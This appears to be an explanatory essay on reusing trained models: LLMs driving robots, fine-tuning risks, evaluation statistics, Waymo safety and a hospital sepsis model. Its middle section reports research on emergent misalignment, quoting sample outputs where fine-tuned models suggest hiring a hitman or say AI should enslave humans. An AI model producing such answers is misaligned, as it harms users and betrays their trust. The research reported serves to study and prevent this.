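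Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a more systematic test from November, in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model practised in five scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Anything the model learned from practice was therefore stored in text files that anyone could read, and its parameters did not change.

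The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model tested lacked certain other skills. Only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

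Four months earlier, in another set of tests, no language model had managed to make the same kind of robot, a G1, stand up from the floor. In *Claude plays robotics*, a report from Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of connecting language models to robots. At one extreme, the model set the force of each motor. At the other, it gave simple commands such as "forward" or "turn" to a separate network that had already learned to walk. Berman and colleagues concluded that language models could not yet control a humanoid without a separately trained network to move the joints.

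The models were also too slow to balance a legged robot in real time, which required about 83 commands a second. They produced one every few seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation between commands to test the models without this time limit. Even so, the best model completed only 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when it moved a robot arm directly. Models did far better when they supervised a network already trained to control the arm, but that network usually scored higher without a supervisor.

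The July and November results do not measure progress cleanly, because a model's score depended as much on the robot and the connection as on the model. The robotics company XDOF made a better comparison by running two generations of Astra through the same 16 tasks on a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. The success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The newer model could tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

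General models now outperform some systems built for a specific task. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in the company's own index of robot control, above every model designed specifically for robots. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, argues that language models may soon be able to use any robot or other device connected to the internet. The essay also notes that these models respond slowly and may be less reliable than established robot software, which matters most where a mistake could hurt someone.

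### Why later uses are hard to control

A new user doesn't need the original training data, because everything the model learned from it is already in the parameters. Koike could use a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures without owning any of them, and supply only his 368 melons.

Fine-tuning also takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original training. For a given language model, training computation grows roughly in line with the number of tokens. If a developer pretrains a model on 6 trillion tokens and someone else fine-tunes it on 3 million, the size of Anthropic's set of advice conversations, one pass through the smaller set takes about a two-millionth of the computation used in pretraining. A developer can try to increase the computation needed for adaptation, but the starting amount is very small.

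The new user may not need the developer's permission or help either. The doctor who saw a use for BakeryScan contacted Brain, which could have refused. But many developers now release models with open weights, which means anyone can download the learned numbers, run the model and train it further. A user can then make a new last layer or a LoRA file on a private computer without the developer knowing.

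It is difficult to leave out only the features an unwanted use would need, because the intended use often needs them too. The last layer, which has 4,098 numbers, could separate ripe fruit from unripe. It could also be placed on top of a network that describes faces and separate people labelled "depressed" from everyone else. In 2022, researchers showed that a model built to design medicines could also propose toxic compounds.

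Developers have more control when they keep the parameters on their own servers and let people use the model only through those servers. They can then see users' instructions and refuse some. But an instruction to pick up a bottle and pour it out can be harmless or dangerous depending on what is in the bottle, which the developer may have no way of knowing.

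## What else changes when a model is trained on one narrow task?

Fine-tuning a language model for one task can also change its other behaviour, which developers usually want to stay the same. The loss measures only how well the model does on the new examples, but the parameters that training adjusts also affect its answers on other subjects.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw the user wasn't warned about. On new programming requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband,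 and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

To measure this emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues chose eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and sampled many answers to each. A language model scored the answers for harm and coherence, and incoherent answers did not count. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that it was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

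Comparisons with other fine-tuned models help narrow down the cause. A model trained in almost the same way on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code is not enough to cause misalignment. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user openly asked for it, for example to teach people about security. That model did not become misaligned either, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model responds to the intent behind the examples. Someone who slips a flaw into code without mentioning it is probably careless or malicious, while someone who supplies one on request is being helpful.

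A comparison model trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but it did not show the same broad misbehaviour as the model trained on insecure code. The insecure-code model usually still refused explicit harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore more than a weaker tendency to refuse.

The comparison with openly requested code gave a different result in a smaller model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the versions trained with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Both rates are low, and Betley and colleagues also found the effect weaker in less capable models and stronger in GPT-4.1, at about 50%. Even so, Nadaf's result means that the evidence for the role of intent comes mainly from larger models.

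Many kinds of bad examples can cause emergent misalignment. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When OpenAI then asked the model for ten ways to get money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

### Old birds and slanted economics

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour on other topics when the examples are harmless. In 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it named bird species, using nineteenth-century names that have since died out. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in that century. It gave the number of American states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model to name only Israeli dishes when asked about food, and its answers to political questions became biased towards Israel.

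In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) studied training examples that a company might plausibly use. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were dry and factually defensible, did not mention parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each set of answers, then asked the resulting models about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. A language model scored each response on a political scale from 0 to 1.

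On average, the right-leaning examples moved the answers 0.186 to the right and the left-leaning ones moved them 0.168 to the left. The balanced examples also moved them somewhat to the right, perhaps because GPT-4.1 started left of that balance. A set of only 50 answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human resources consultant, had about 90% of the effect of the left-leaning economics examples. Training also changed the models' choices between literal directions. They chose options such as "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 47% of the time before training, 54% after training on right-leaning economics and 42% after training on left-leaning economics.

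These averages come from questions that Graham and colleagues picked themselves. On an existing set of opinion survey questions, the models shifted in the expected directions, but only slightly. Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model, shifted less than GPT-4.1.

The tone of training examples can affect a model's behavior, as can their content. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate food-safety answers in the voice of a wellness magazine. After training on the rewritten answers, the model pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions. Its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

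OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to "Nerdy", an optional personality. The reward used to train Nerdy tended to favor answers that mentioned these creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to responses with them. Later models probably learned the habit from earlier models' answers, which OpenAI reused as training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training examples with creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

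### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The bird examples are another case of underspecification. They fit a model that writes as if it lived in the nineteenth century, and they fit a modern assistant that uses old names only for birds. Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the outcome with Bayes' rule, which for two candidate rules is

odds after the examples = odds before × (probability of the examples under rule A ÷ probability under rule B)

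Suppose the original assistant would use an old bird name 1% of the time and a nineteenth-century speaker would use one 50% of the time. Each example of an old name then favours the nineteenth-century speaker by 50 to 1, and ten examples favour it by about 10¹⁷ to 1. But an assistant that is old-fashioned only about birds would also use an old name 50% of the time. No number of examples can favour one of these two over the other, so their relative odds stay what they were before training. Pretraining texts contain many nineteenth-century speakers, and presumably none who are old-fashioned only about birds. Betley, Cocola and colleagues regard this explanation as speculative and after the fact, and say it would not have let them predict the result.

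Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, trained models on harmful examples from one subject. They got some of the models to misbehave only on that subject by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers. Models that misbehaved more generally had a lower training loss, and their solution held up better when the researchers disturbed it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for better-behaved models by changing how the size of the training steps varied over time. They found no run that was much better behaved at the same loss, and in most of their experiments misalignment grew as the loss on the narrow examples fell.

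The general solution's lower loss seems odd, because a model that misbehaves only on medical questions should fit bad medical advice just as well. One possible reason is that the narrow model sometimes fails to classify a question as medical. Suppose a generally misaligned model gives the bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 0.36. A narrow model gives that answer a probability of 0.8 when it classifies the question as medical, but only 0.01 in the 5% of cases when it does not. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.22 + 0.05 × 4.61 = 0.44, which is higher than the general model's loss even though the narrow model does better on 95% of the examples. Capable models rarely misclassify medical questions, so this is unlikely to be the full reason.

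Nadaf argues that training strengthens a persona the model already has. Nadaf ran identical answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and compared the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Since the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected the kind of speaker. The differences pointed in similar directions for all four subjects tested, even though the model had not yet been fine-tuned on bad examples.

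Nadaf then removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%.

This is strong evidence that the directions can produce broad misbehaviour, at least in the one model tested. It is weaker evidence that they explain why misbehaviour spreads beyond the narrow task, because removing them also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice. The model may have lost the ability to represent a bad adviser. Nadaf also took the directions from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so they do not show whether the persona dates from pretraining.

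Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They predict misbehaviour from how close a question is to the training examples. For each question, they took the original model's activations as a list of numbers and compared it with the average list for the training prompts:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two lists

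If the training average is (1, 0), a question at (0.8, 0.6) has a distance of 0.2 and one at (0.6, 0.8) has a distance of 0.4. Li and colleagues expected the first question to get a more harmful answer. They tested this with 822 chatbot prompts in 12 combinations of model and training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a more distant question always got a less harmful answer. They averaged the scores of questions in groups of up to 20 and used the best layer in each case, so individual questions are probably harder to predict.

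They then compared fine-tuning with two ways of prompting a model to misbehave, averaging over four models.

| How the model came to misbehave | Correlation between distance and harm | Average harm score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | 27.7 |
| Instruction to act evil | −0.08 | 49.9 |
| Eight harmful answers in the prompt | +0.43 | 17.5 |

Fine-tuning produced the expected pattern in every model, but instructing the models to act evil did not. With the instruction, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, so the average is misleading.

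The format of the training examples also affects how closely they resemble a question the model is later asked. Li and colleagues rewrote training sets between advice and code while keeping the content the same, and the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. This fits an earlier finding by Betley and colleagues that models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when the question asked for a reply in the form of code.

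Fine-tuning may also cause misalignment by making a model forget its safety training, which lets habits from pretraining return. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written on a public question site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some, which is hard to attribute to bad intent. However, forgetting safety training can't be the only cause, because Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a pretrained model that had never had safety training. That model gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, and at a much lower rate after training on secure code.

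### What would separate the explanations

These explanations are partly compatible. A persona could make the general solution easy to learn, and questions close to the training data could bring it out most strongly. But the explanations predict different results when the training data changes.

If one shared persona causes emergent misalignment, models trained on different bad examples should change in similar ways. Nadaf found this in three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. But Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the changes caused by medical advice and by insecure code in the model Olmo 3.1. Removing the medical model's direction of change lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. The three kinds of advice may be too alike to test the idea, so repeating both experiments on the same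 model, with advice and code, would be a better test.

Distance from the training prompts has the opposite weakness. It can predict where misbehaviour will appear, but because the secure and insecure code examples share the same prompts, and Li and colleagues calculate distance from those prompts, it can't explain why only one of the two sets causes misbehaviour. Researchers could test whether distance is enough to explain the pattern of misbehaviour across questions by keeping the prompts fixed and varying only what the responses imply about the speaker. If the pattern changed, distance would not be enough.

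Soligo and colleagues' narrowly misaligned models would be another useful test case. If such a model gives bad medical advice without using Nadaf's persona directions, those directions are specific to the spread of misalignment beyond the narrow task. If it can't give bad advice without them either, Nadaf's experiment mainly shows that a model lacking those directions can't learn to give bad advice.

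Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, observe that researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other. Their benchmark, EMERGE, provides a common set of measurements. It tests eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), on 3,202 items. For each behaviour, it calculates

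shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A rise from 50% to 70% gives a shift of 0.4, because the rate has risen by 40% of the gap between 50% and the worst possible rate, 100%. EMERGE leaves out items on the same subject as the training data, because bad medical advice from a model trained to give it is not evidence that bad behaviour has spread to other subjects.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 sets of bad examples. The average shift in behaviour ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions tracked the overall shift fairly well but often didn't show which behaviours had changed. On average, the eight models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on those questions, even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Of 1,317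 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

A model can also score badly because it has become less capable. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on ordinary ability tests, so lost ability may explain part of its high shift. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may have come from the LoRA training, which left part of the model's unusual design unchanged. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

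Superficial features of the training data can also distort results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice realigned a misaligned model, which stayed well behaved even after more training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were of similar length, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

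### Losing a trained behaviour or an old skill

Shared parameters let what a model learns from new examples spread to other tasks, but they can also make it forget an old task. Pomerleau's steering network, for example, forgot how to handle curves after training on a long straight road. The same problem can occur in a model with only two parameters. Suppose the model's output is a on an old task, where the correct value is 1, and a + b on a new task, where the correct value is 3. The model starts with a = 1 and b = 0, so it gets the old task right. On the new examples, the error has the same slope with respect to a and b, so gradient descent raises both equally, which moves the output on the old task away from 1.

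| Training | a | b | Old task (should be 1) | New task (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New examples only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New examples, then old ones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New and old examples together | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Training a model on new examples makes it worse at the old task, and retraining it on the old examples then makes it worse at the new one. It does both tasks well only when it is trained on both sets of examples together.

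de la Fuente and Conmy found the same pattern in Qwen3-32B. They fine-tuned it on responses by Claude that apply a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to do harm out of self-interest in staged tests. The training also lowered its accuracy on the GPQA science questions. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to ordinary requests from the start recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the good behaviour. Adding such answers only at the end also recovered accuracy, but the good behaviour wore off. Answers by Claude Sonnet to the same requests did not restore accuracy, so the old material seems to help only if it resembles the model's own writing.

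As later training erased up to 88% of another model's improvement in behaviour, the model's GPQA accuracy recovered. A company that fine-tuned a well-behaved model on harmless examples and tested only its abilities could therefore conclude that the model had improved.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest way to prevent emergent misalignment is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that it usually appears late, after a model has nearly finished learning its task. Stopping before that point eliminated it and kept 93% of task performance on average. In medical fine-tuning, where the unwanted behaviour was closer to the task, stopping early prevented untruthful answers from spreading in only 67% of cases. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful, because their Qwen model kept getting better at its task after misalignment had begun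 to grow. In such a case, stopping before misalignment grows would mean giving up some of the skill that the training was for.

Mixing in general examples helps, but the amount needed varies. Graham and colleagues added one ordinary example for every slanted economics example. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still leaned left in all ten subject areas tested, while the right-leaning model still had a clear shift in only two. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared four defences a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. One penalised the model for moving away from a safe model's answers. Mixing in general examples worked best overall when they chose the examples by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted the text.

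Editing a model after training has worked less well. Nadaf tried three ways of removing the persona from the parameters of models that were already misaligned, and none removed the misbehaviour. Blocking the persona during training prevented the misbehaviour, but the model also failed to learn its task. That would be acceptable if the task were giving bad medical advice, which few developers want to teach, but not if the model has to write insecure code for security tests.

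Inoculation prompting uses the idea behind the openly requested code. Developers add a short instruction describing the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model (*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, 2026). The model learns to connect the trait with the instruction instead of showing it everywhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the method cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, but warns that common remedies can hide the behaviour rather than remove it.

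*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a version of inoculation prompting that prepares the model in an earlier stage of training. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the prepared model gave misaligned answers on other subjects 17% of the time, compared with 41% without the preparation. Ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well on other subjects and better on risky advice itself.

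Both versions require developers to have some idea of which trait to prevent. Betley, Cocola and colleagues expect inoculation prompting to work on their models, but they doubt that developers would know what to write in the instruction. For example, someone training a model on old bird names would have to anticipate that the model might start answering as if it were still the nineteenth century.

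## How can a system be tested for a use nobody planned?

Counting a model's mistakes on held-out examples gives a good estimate of its error rate on more examples of the same kind. Statisticians can also calculate how far off that estimate is likely to be, but for a new setting the calculation needs assumptions that are hard to check. This method can't be applied to a use nobody has thought of yet, because there are no examples of it to test the model on.

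### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose a machine misgrades 100 of 1,000 test cucumbers, an error rate of 10%. Another 1,000 cucumbers would have given a slightly different figure. The true error rate is the one the developer would get by testing every cucumber that the sample could have included. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the measured rate is likely to be from the true one. With n randomly chosen test cases, there is at least a 95% chance that the two differ by no more than

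√(ln(2/0.05) ÷ 2n)

For 1,000 cases, the margin is √(3.69 ÷ 2,000) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably between 5.7% and 14.3%. This margin is wide because the formula works for any model and any error rate. A calculation that uses the measured 10% error rate gives a margin of about 1.9 points.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many test cases, and small tests have wide margins. Hoshino and colleagues tested their cucumber grader on 70 images and measured 79.1% agreement. A test that size has a margin of 16 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 63% to 95%.

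The guarantee also assumes that the developer did not use the test to choose the model. Someone who tries 100 models on the same 1,000 pictures and keeps the best has probably picked one whose score was partly luck. A margin of 6.4 points is wide enough to cover all 100 models at once.

None of this helps if the test cases differ from the cases in use. Koike's second sorter was tested on 1,500 sets of images, which gave a margin of 3.5 points, but its accuracy dropped by more than 20 points in the garage.

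### What theory offers for a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a model can do after a move:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + distance between the settings + λ

The distance between two settings is the largest change, across all pairs of rules the model could have learned, in how often the two rules disagree. The farmer photographed straight cucumbers in the morning and crooked ones in the afternoon, so the shape rule and the light rule never disagree in her photographs. If she later sorts equal numbers of both kinds all day, those two rules disagree on half of the cucumbers. No other pair of her four rules disagrees more, so the distance is 0.5.

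The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single rule makes across the two settings. Here it is zero, because the shape rule is always right. If the trained machine made no mistakes on her photographs, the bound is 0 + 0.5 + 0, so the machine will get at most half of the new cucumbers wrong. The bound is the same for a machine that learned the light rule, which would get exactly half wrong, and for one that learned the shape rule, which would get none wrong.

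A developer can estimate the distance from unlabelled pictures of the new setting, but λ depends on the correct answers there. Developers usually assume λ is small, which is reasonable if only the light has changed, but not if the task has. Suppose a pickle maker wants crooked cucumbers because they are cheap, and labels those "good". The pictures are the same as before, so the distance is zero. But any rule that grades a cucumber correctly for the farmer grades it wrongly for the pickle maker, so λ is 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

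In a milder case, two farms might disagree about 30% of their cucumbers, which makes λ at least 0.3. Finding this out requires labels from the second farm, and anyone who has those labels can test the machine on them directly. The formula does not apply if the new task has different categories, such as ripe and unripe, because the old outputs do not answer the new question.

### How many miles make a safe car?

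Driving is a well-defined task with a vast number of test cases, but the failures that matter most are very rare. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove they are safe. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report.

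The figure follows from a short calculation. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

e^(−r × n)

With r at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and n at 275 million miles, r × n is about 3, so cars as dangerous as human drivers would have a chance of e⁻³, or about 5%, of driving that far without a death. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles if there is one death, and to about 578 million if there are two.

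A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before the cars went on sale.

Ten years later, Waymo's cars had covered about that distance, mostly by carrying passengers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, describes the company's September analysis of 271 million driverless miles. Waymo calculated that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together, the two figures imply that Waymo's cars had roughly 185 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,025.

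This is strong evidence about injuries, because a difference of that size could not plausibly be luck. But it depends on a fair estimate of how people would have driven on the same roads, and Waymo made that estimate itself. An independent study with less data, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, also found a large difference. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles. The advantage may not hold in every city, as Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

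The evidence about deaths is weaker. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of their standard. Waymo also keeps updating its software, so adding up all the miles assumes that the current version is at least as safe as the earlier ones that drove most of them.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

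Waymo's injury figures did not show a problem that got its cars banned from California's freeways in November 2026. In June, the company had recalled almost 3,900 cars to fix their software after cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that some had driven past ramp closure signs.

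It happened again in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service an imminent hazard and barred it from 11 November until Waymo could show that it had fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped all freeway driving in the United States, which it had allowed in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

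Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, so these incidents could not appear in a count of injury crashes. Suppose a car encounters a closed lane once every 100,000 miles and wrongly enters one in every 50. Over 271 million miles, that makes about 2,700 closures and 54 wrong entries. If the cars happen to miss the construction workers each time, the company's safety record does not get worse, and its average can be accurate even though the workers are in real danger.

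Correcting known failures does not guarantee that similar ones will stop. The June recall did not keep cars out of the closure on Route 101, although the circumstances may have differed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) mentions a federal investigation into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to prevent this, but most of the violations came after the update. That comparison is rough because the number of violations also depends on how many miles the cars drove before and after the update.

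In late November, Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned the closed lanes, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Testers probably would not have thought to include that situation in advance.

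All these failures occurred in the use Waymo had planned. If someone adapted its driving model for a delivery robot on pavements, the 271 million miles would provide very little evidence that the robot was safe.

### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Hospitals have more experience with moving a finished model to a new place. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis.

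The researchers measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported. It also missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients and often raised false alarms, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

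Epic disputed the study, and part of the disagreement was about which patients to label as having sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the billing codes it used as labels were too imprecise to mean much to a hospital or its patients. The model could therefore score well against Epic's labels and poorly against the researchers' own.

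In later tests elsewhere, the area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

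One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection, so the order can raise the score without giving them any new information.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had fine-tuned it. To compare the health systems, they set the alarm at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

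| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Area under the curve | Score that triggers the alarm | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but a hospital could not safely copy another hospital's alarm threshold. At Michigan, catching 60% of cases takes a threshold of 14, so Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% there.

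The share of correct alarms also depends on how common sepsis is. At Michigan, the alarm flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without. Among 1,000 patients, 41 have sepsis and the alarm catches about 25 of them, but it also flags 163 others, so 13% of the flagged patients have sepsis. If a hospital with half as much sepsis used the same model with the same error rates, the alarm would catch about 12 patients with sepsis per 1,000 and flag 167 others, so only 7% of the flagged patients would have sepsis.

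These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before the results of a standard blood count were available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable for them. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases the alarm catches there from 60% to about 42%. A hospital with faster blood tests would leave out fewer patients, even with the same model.

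Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. Many hospitals install such tools without doing so. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

### Performance as a property of the whole system

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that the performance and fairness people care about belong to the whole system, including the people who use the model and the institution they work in, and not to the model alone. The "portability trap" is their name for assuming that a model that worked well in one social setting will work well in another.

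Their main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. A developer may guarantee that the software's recommendations treat two groups equally, but judges decide whom to detain. Suppose the software recommends detaining 20% of each group. If judges follow every recommendation to detain in one group but only half in the other, they detain 20% of the first and 10% of the second. Defendants are then treated unequally even though the guarantee about the software still holds.

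The harm a mistake does also depends on what happens next. If software that screens job applications lets through a weak candidate, the employer wastes an interview. If it rejects a strong one, the candidate has no further chance. In a criminal court, wrongly labelling someone as dangerous can keep that person in jail. Selbst and colleagues therefore think that no single definition of fairness, such as equal rates of one kind of error, can be right for both hiring and criminal courts.

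Another example comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators in West Africa. The equipment failed because its engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or measure and pay for electricity.

A deeper objection to the transfer bound than the difficulty of estimating λ is that the bound describes a setting only by its inputs and correct answers. According to Selbst and colleagues, that leaves out too much, such as a judge who might ignore a score. Deploying a model can also change the setting. Sepsis alarms may lead doctors to order more antibiotics and laboratory tests, and Wong and colleagues used those same orders to decide which patients had sepsis. An alarm could therefore look accurate partly because it prompted the orders. Wong and colleagues think this was a small problem in their study, because all four health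 systems already used the older alarm and sepsis rates stayed about the same.

The argument is strongest for fairness, which depends on what people do with a prediction. Some kinds of performance carry over better. The second sepsis model ranked patients fairly well at all four health systems, although part of that must have come from fine-tuning at each one, and nobody there tested the model without it. The alarm threshold and the number of false alarms did not carry over, and these matter more to the nurse who has to respond.

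Selbst and colleagues suggest that developers include at least one social element, such as the judge, when testing a technical one, without asking them to model an entire society. This makes a test more useful for a known setting but less useful elsewhere. A result that reflects how judges in one county respond to the scores may not hold in the next county, and is even less likely to hold in a hospital.

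### Does the test measure what the use requires?

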